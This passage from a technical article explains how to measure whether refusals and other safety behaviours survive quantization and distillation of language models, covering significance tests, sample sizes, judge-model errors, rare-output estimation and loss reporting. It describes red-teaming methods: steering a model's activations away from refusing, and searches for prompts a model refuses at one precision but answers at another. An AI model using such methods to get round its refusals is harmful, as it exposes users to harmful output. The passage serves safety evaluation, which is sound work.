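McNemar's test ignores the 333 prompts on which the two models got the same label. If rounding had no tendency in either direction, each of the other 67 labels would be equally likely to change either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 is

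$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{13}\binom{67}{i}\frac{1}{2^{67}}\approx 4.5\times10^{-7}$$

or about one in two million. The shift is (13 − 54)/400, or −10.3 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. If the two models had received different sets of 400 prompts, the standard error would have been 3.4 points, because one set might have been harder than the other.

A developer who tests many copies and slices will find some "significant" shifts by chance. To guard against this, Kaya used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, and retested surprising results on new prompts. On the first 200 jailbreak prompts, the copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original, with 24 labels changing toward compliance and 4 away from it. But on the 400 new prompts, the difference was only the 3.8 points mentioned above.

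### How many prompts a slice needs

If a share d of n labels changes with no overall tendency, chance alone moves the compliance rate by a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

With 400 prompts and 10 percent churn, the standard error of the shift is 1.6 points, so shifts under about 3 points are indistinguishable from noise. The exact test is slightly stricter, requiring the 40 changed labels to split at least 27 to 13, a shift of 3.5 points.

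A true shift that only just reaches the threshold would still escape detection about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer needs roughly this many prompts:

| True shift | 10% churn | 20% churn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |

HarmBench's text set, SORRY-Bench and AdvBench each contain 400 to 520 prompts. Any one of them is therefore large enough to reliably detect a shift of about 4 percentage points if 10 percent of prompts change outcome between the original and compressed models, or about 6 points if 20 percent do.

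To show that a behavior survived, a developer should choose a tolerable shift in advance and check that the plausible range lies within it. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, since the test may have been too small to detect a loss. Kaya required the 90 percent confidence interval to fall within 5 points of zero. By the judge model's labels, the copies of Llama-3.2-3B (−3.0 to +3.0) and Qwen3-4B (−3.6 to +0.4) met this requirement when the models had to continue a compliant reply. Neither met it on the smaller set of human labels, because the intervals were too wide.

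### Measuring the noise

In Kaya's test, up to 10 percent of labels changed in the 8-bit copies, which served as the noise control, and 8 to 18.5 percent changed in the 4-bit copies. Even the higher figure is less alarming than it looks, because when Kaya sampled replies from the full-precision Llama twice, 18.9 percent of labels differed, compared with 19.4 percent between a full-precision run and a 4-bit run.

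The serving setup adds noise too. Blagojevich and Sunderland gave their two multiple-choice models 2,400 questions and changed one thing at a time. The figures are percentages of answers that changed:

| Change | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server, 16-bit original | 0 | 0–0.17 |
| Restarting the server, NVFP4 copy | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Different batch size | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Different serving software | 0.25–0.33 | 0.54–0.67 |
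| 8-bit copies | 0.88–2.12 | 1.04–1.62 |
| 4-bit copies | 5.79 | 3.50–5.67 |

Two servers running the same NVFP4 copy with identical settings gave different answers almost as often as an 8-bit copy and its original did. Nvidia uses QAD with NVFP4, so a developer testing a QAD copy should restart the server at least once and repeat the tests. Free-form replies probably vary more, because one changed token can change all the text after it.

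An 8-bit control needs an unquantized key-value cache, because 8-bit caches can themselves weaken refusals. The control measures only the noise from running the models. Distillation results also vary between training runs, and a developer can measure that variation only by training the student again with a different random seed.

### Errors in the labels

A judge model that misses harmful replies usually makes a shift look smaller. If the judge flags a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and both shares are the same for the two models, then

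$$\text{measured shift}=(s-f)\times\text{true shift}$$

Kaya's judge flagged 21.1 percent of replies from the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B as harmful, compared with 38.3 percent in the human labels. The judge's precision implies that it caught about half of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the others. At those rates, a true 10-point change in the share of harmful replies would appear as a change of about 4.6 points. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 27.9 percent of the replies that hit the length limit but only 12.9 percent of those that ended before it, so letting replies finish would remove some of the error.

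If compression changes how a model writes, the judge may make different errors on the original and compressed models, which can make behavior appear to change when it hasn't. For one compressed copy, Kadadekar found that a keyword detector and a judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. Two judge models agreed on 91.1 percent of refusal labels but only 73.8 percent of TruthfulQA labels, so measured changes in truthfulness deserve more doubt than measured changes in refusal.

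Percent agreement flatters a judge when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kaya's judge agreed with the human labels on 90 percent of Qwen3-4B's replies, but kappa was only 0.52 because that model seldom complied.

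Hand-labelling every reply is slow, so Kaya concentrated on the informative pairs of replies. For each model, these were all the pairs in which the judge had labelled the two replies differently, plus 25 random pairs in which it had labelled both harmful and 25 in which it had labelled both harmless. This reduced the work from 1,686 pairs to 400 across the three models, and Kaya weighted the results to represent all 562 prompts. Sampling made the estimates less precise. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 25 pairs that the judge had labelled harmless represented 393 prompts, so changing one label among them could move the estimated shift by almost 3 points.

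### Agreement on decisions

A student can imitate its teacher's wording without making the same decisions. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, proposes measuring policy-level disagreement:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi(x,T(x))\neq\pi(x,S(x))\big]$$

T(x) and S(x) are the teacher's and student's replies to prompt x, and π labels each reply by, for example, whether it refuses, recommends a doctor or reveals private information. When the label is compliance, this measure equals churn.

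Hasan trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the written answers of a 3-billion-parameter one. As the number of training answers rose from 500 to 4,000, the similarity in meaning between the two models' replies rose from 0.834 to 0.863. Their agreement on whether to refuse rose only slightly, from 86.1 to 87.6 percent.

Even 87.6 percent may be poor agreement. The figures appear to cover all 1,000 test prompts, of which only about 120 concerned safety. If the teacher refused exactly those 120 and the student refused nothing, they would agree on 88 percent of prompts, but kappa would be zero. Policy-level disagreement is therefore much more informative when measured only on prompts that call for the behavior.

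### Estimating the rate of rare outputs

If n independent samples contain no failure, the highest failure rate r still plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A model that shows no failures in 300 trials could therefore still fail 1 percent of the time. By the same formula, a developer needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behavior at least once. Comparing two models takes far more samples. A developer would need roughly 230,000 from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a copy's rate had doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

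Small samples can also put two models in the wrong order. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

**Probabilities at deciding tokens.** A developer can read the probability that each model starts its reply with "Sure" from the model's output, without sampling. Jones and colleagues used this method to measure the probability of one harmful sentence, or of a key word in that sentence given the words before it. Both measurements take one pass through the model, but they rely on the chosen words representing the whole behavior. The sentence measurement misses every rewording, and the key-word measurement applies to a user who can write the start of the model's reply.

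When a model has been compressed, a test also relies on the copy expressing the behavior in the same words as the original. Kadadekar found that copies that lost refusals tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. Many replies from Kaya's copy of Qwen2.5-3B began like refusals and then started to comply. Checking only the first token would miss this, so it is better to measure several token positions.

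**Extrapolating from many prompts.** Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than the developer can test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the behavior, and assume that the highest ones follow a power law. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

The method estimates C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The left side falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more drops of a third give 6.1 and 4.1, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a probability above 0.2 percent, and one in 100,000 should have a probability above 1.7 percent.

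When Jones and colleagues tested the method on specific harmful outputs, 72 percent of its forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth, and 34 percent were too low. They checked it for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts and that the test set is large enough to show the shape of the tail. With errors this large, the method could detect a hundredfold increase in how dangerous a copy is, but probably not a doubling.

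**Importance sampling** draws replies from a deliberately unsafe model and corrects for having done so. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an earlier study from 2024, found that it beat ordinary sampling on small models. Angell and colleagues extended the idea to judged replies from chat models. They make the unsafe version by shifting the original's activations away from refusing, then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original was to write it:

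$$\hat r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe model give to reply x<sub>i</sub>, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives harmful replies once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe model once in five, and both produce the same mix of harmful replies. Of 500 samples from the unsafe model, about 100 would be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is therefore (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original would usually contain no harmful replies.

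In tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination. The advantage was larger for sycophancy because it was rarer. The method requires a reliable judge and access to the weights. It also assumes that the unsafe model can produce every harmful reply the original can. If the unsafe model almost never writes one kind of harmful reply, a sample of ordinary size will probably miss that kind and give too low an estimate.

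A developer could also use the formula to reweight one set of replies for both teacher and student. If the student is a close copy of the teacher, as a QAD model is, much of the sampling error should cancel out when the two are compared, though Angell and colleagues did not try this.

An estimate for one wording of a request does not reliably predict the results for other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent with the worst rewording. A slice should therefore include several wordings of each request.

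### Searching for differences

A developer can also search for prompts on which the original and compressed models behave differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* that a targeted search could usually produce a prompt that a model refused at one precision and answered at another. Even between two 16-bit formats, the average success rate was 84 percent. Finding such a prompt therefore doesn't by itself show that compression removed a behavior. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to occur in use and miss other failures.

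Other methods look for changes that nobody specified in advance. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. One of its methods has a language model list the differences in each pair of replies, then groups similar differences and summarizes each group as a hypothesis. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) typically shows a language model 20 pairs of replies, asks for a hypothesis about how they differ, and tests it on held-out prompts. Both approaches can detect a lost behavior only if the prompts give it a chance to appear. If one ordinary prompt in a thousand is harmful, a set of 1,000 would contain about one harmful prompt, so the developer should run the search on each slice as well.

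Prompts that reveal a difference between teacher and student may not be the best ones for training the student to remove it. Hasan chose training prompts on which the two models disagreed most, but this did not consistently beat choosing prompts at random.

### Cheap screens

Testing every slice of every copy takes a lot of work, so Kadadekar proposed a screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index, to decide which copies need full safety tests. The index measures how much the form of a copy's refusals has changed, using four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are distributed, and the average length. It scales each change to between 0 and 1 and adds them up, giving more weight to features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals.

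With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten copies that had lost many refusals while keeping all or nearly all of their text quality. It cleared 23 of the 45 compressed copies. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using these same copies. Kadadekar got the same result after recalculating the weights with one copy left out at a time, but that check kept the features and cutoff fixed, so it can't rule out that they suit only these copies. The reported lower confidence limit of 72 percent for the detection rate doesn't account for that possibility either.

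Flagging every AWQ and GPTQ copy and every GGUF copy below 4 bits would have done almost as well on the same data. This much simpler rule also catches all ten and clears 22, and it doesn't require reading any replies. It too was chosen after seeing the results, but its performance shows that these ten cases are weak evidence of the index's value for new copies. The share of distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten.

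The index also saves less work than it seems to, because a developer must first run the copy on prompts that draw refusals, and labelling the replies takes less effort than producing them. The index could still help developers decide which replies people should read.

Screens based on a model's internals did worse. Kadadekar compared the direction associated with refusing in 11 quantized copies to the same direction in their originals. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Changes in uncertainty about the first token did not separate dangerous copies from the others either.

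### Reporting the losses

Wang's Distillation Loss Statement gives developers a standard way to report such results. It has eight items, and it suits quantized copies as well as distilled ones. Filled in with Kaya's results for Llama-3.2-3B and an invented use, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Chat assistant on laptops |
| Primary metric | Log-likelihood of the original's harmless replies, down 0.038 nats per token |
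| Critical capabilities beyond that metric | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
| Preservation targets | The original's decisions on the same prompts |
| Stress distributions | 400 harmful jailbreaks, 210 harmless requests in the same style, 250 plainly worded harmless requests |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Complies with 10.3 points fewer jailbreaks; refuses 5.7 points more of the harmless requests in that style; no data on honesty or rare outputs |
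| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Extra refusals acceptable for casual use |
| Deployment implication | Unsuitable where users often write elaborate role-play prompts |

Wang sets no numerical limits, because a change in refusals that is tolerable in a creative-writing assistant may be unacceptable in a safety-critical one. Wang accepts that a narrow, low-risk task may need only a short statement. Wang answers the objection that measuring losses takes too many resources by asking developers to measure only those that matter for the intended use, and to say when no suitable measure exists. Developers who can't access the teacher's internals can still compare behavior and disclose what they could not measure.

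The template doesn't include sample sizes or a noise baseline, so a developer could report "no loss observed" after testing only 50 prompts. The entry for observed losses should therefore include the confidence interval (−14.0 to −6.2 points for the jailbreaks) and the 8-bit copy's shift (−1.3 points).

Published reports on compressed models often contain much less. The 50 distillation papers in Wang's checklist, which is not a systematic survey, mainly report how much of the main score the student kept. Nvidia's paper on QAD reports recovered accuracy but no refusal or honesty tests. Blagojevich and Sunderland found model cards that report how often a quantized copy's answers agree with the original's, such as 96.9 percent for one 4-bit copy, but none that compares this figure with the noise from restarting the server. These few examples do not establish how often developers publish separate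 safety results for compressed releases.
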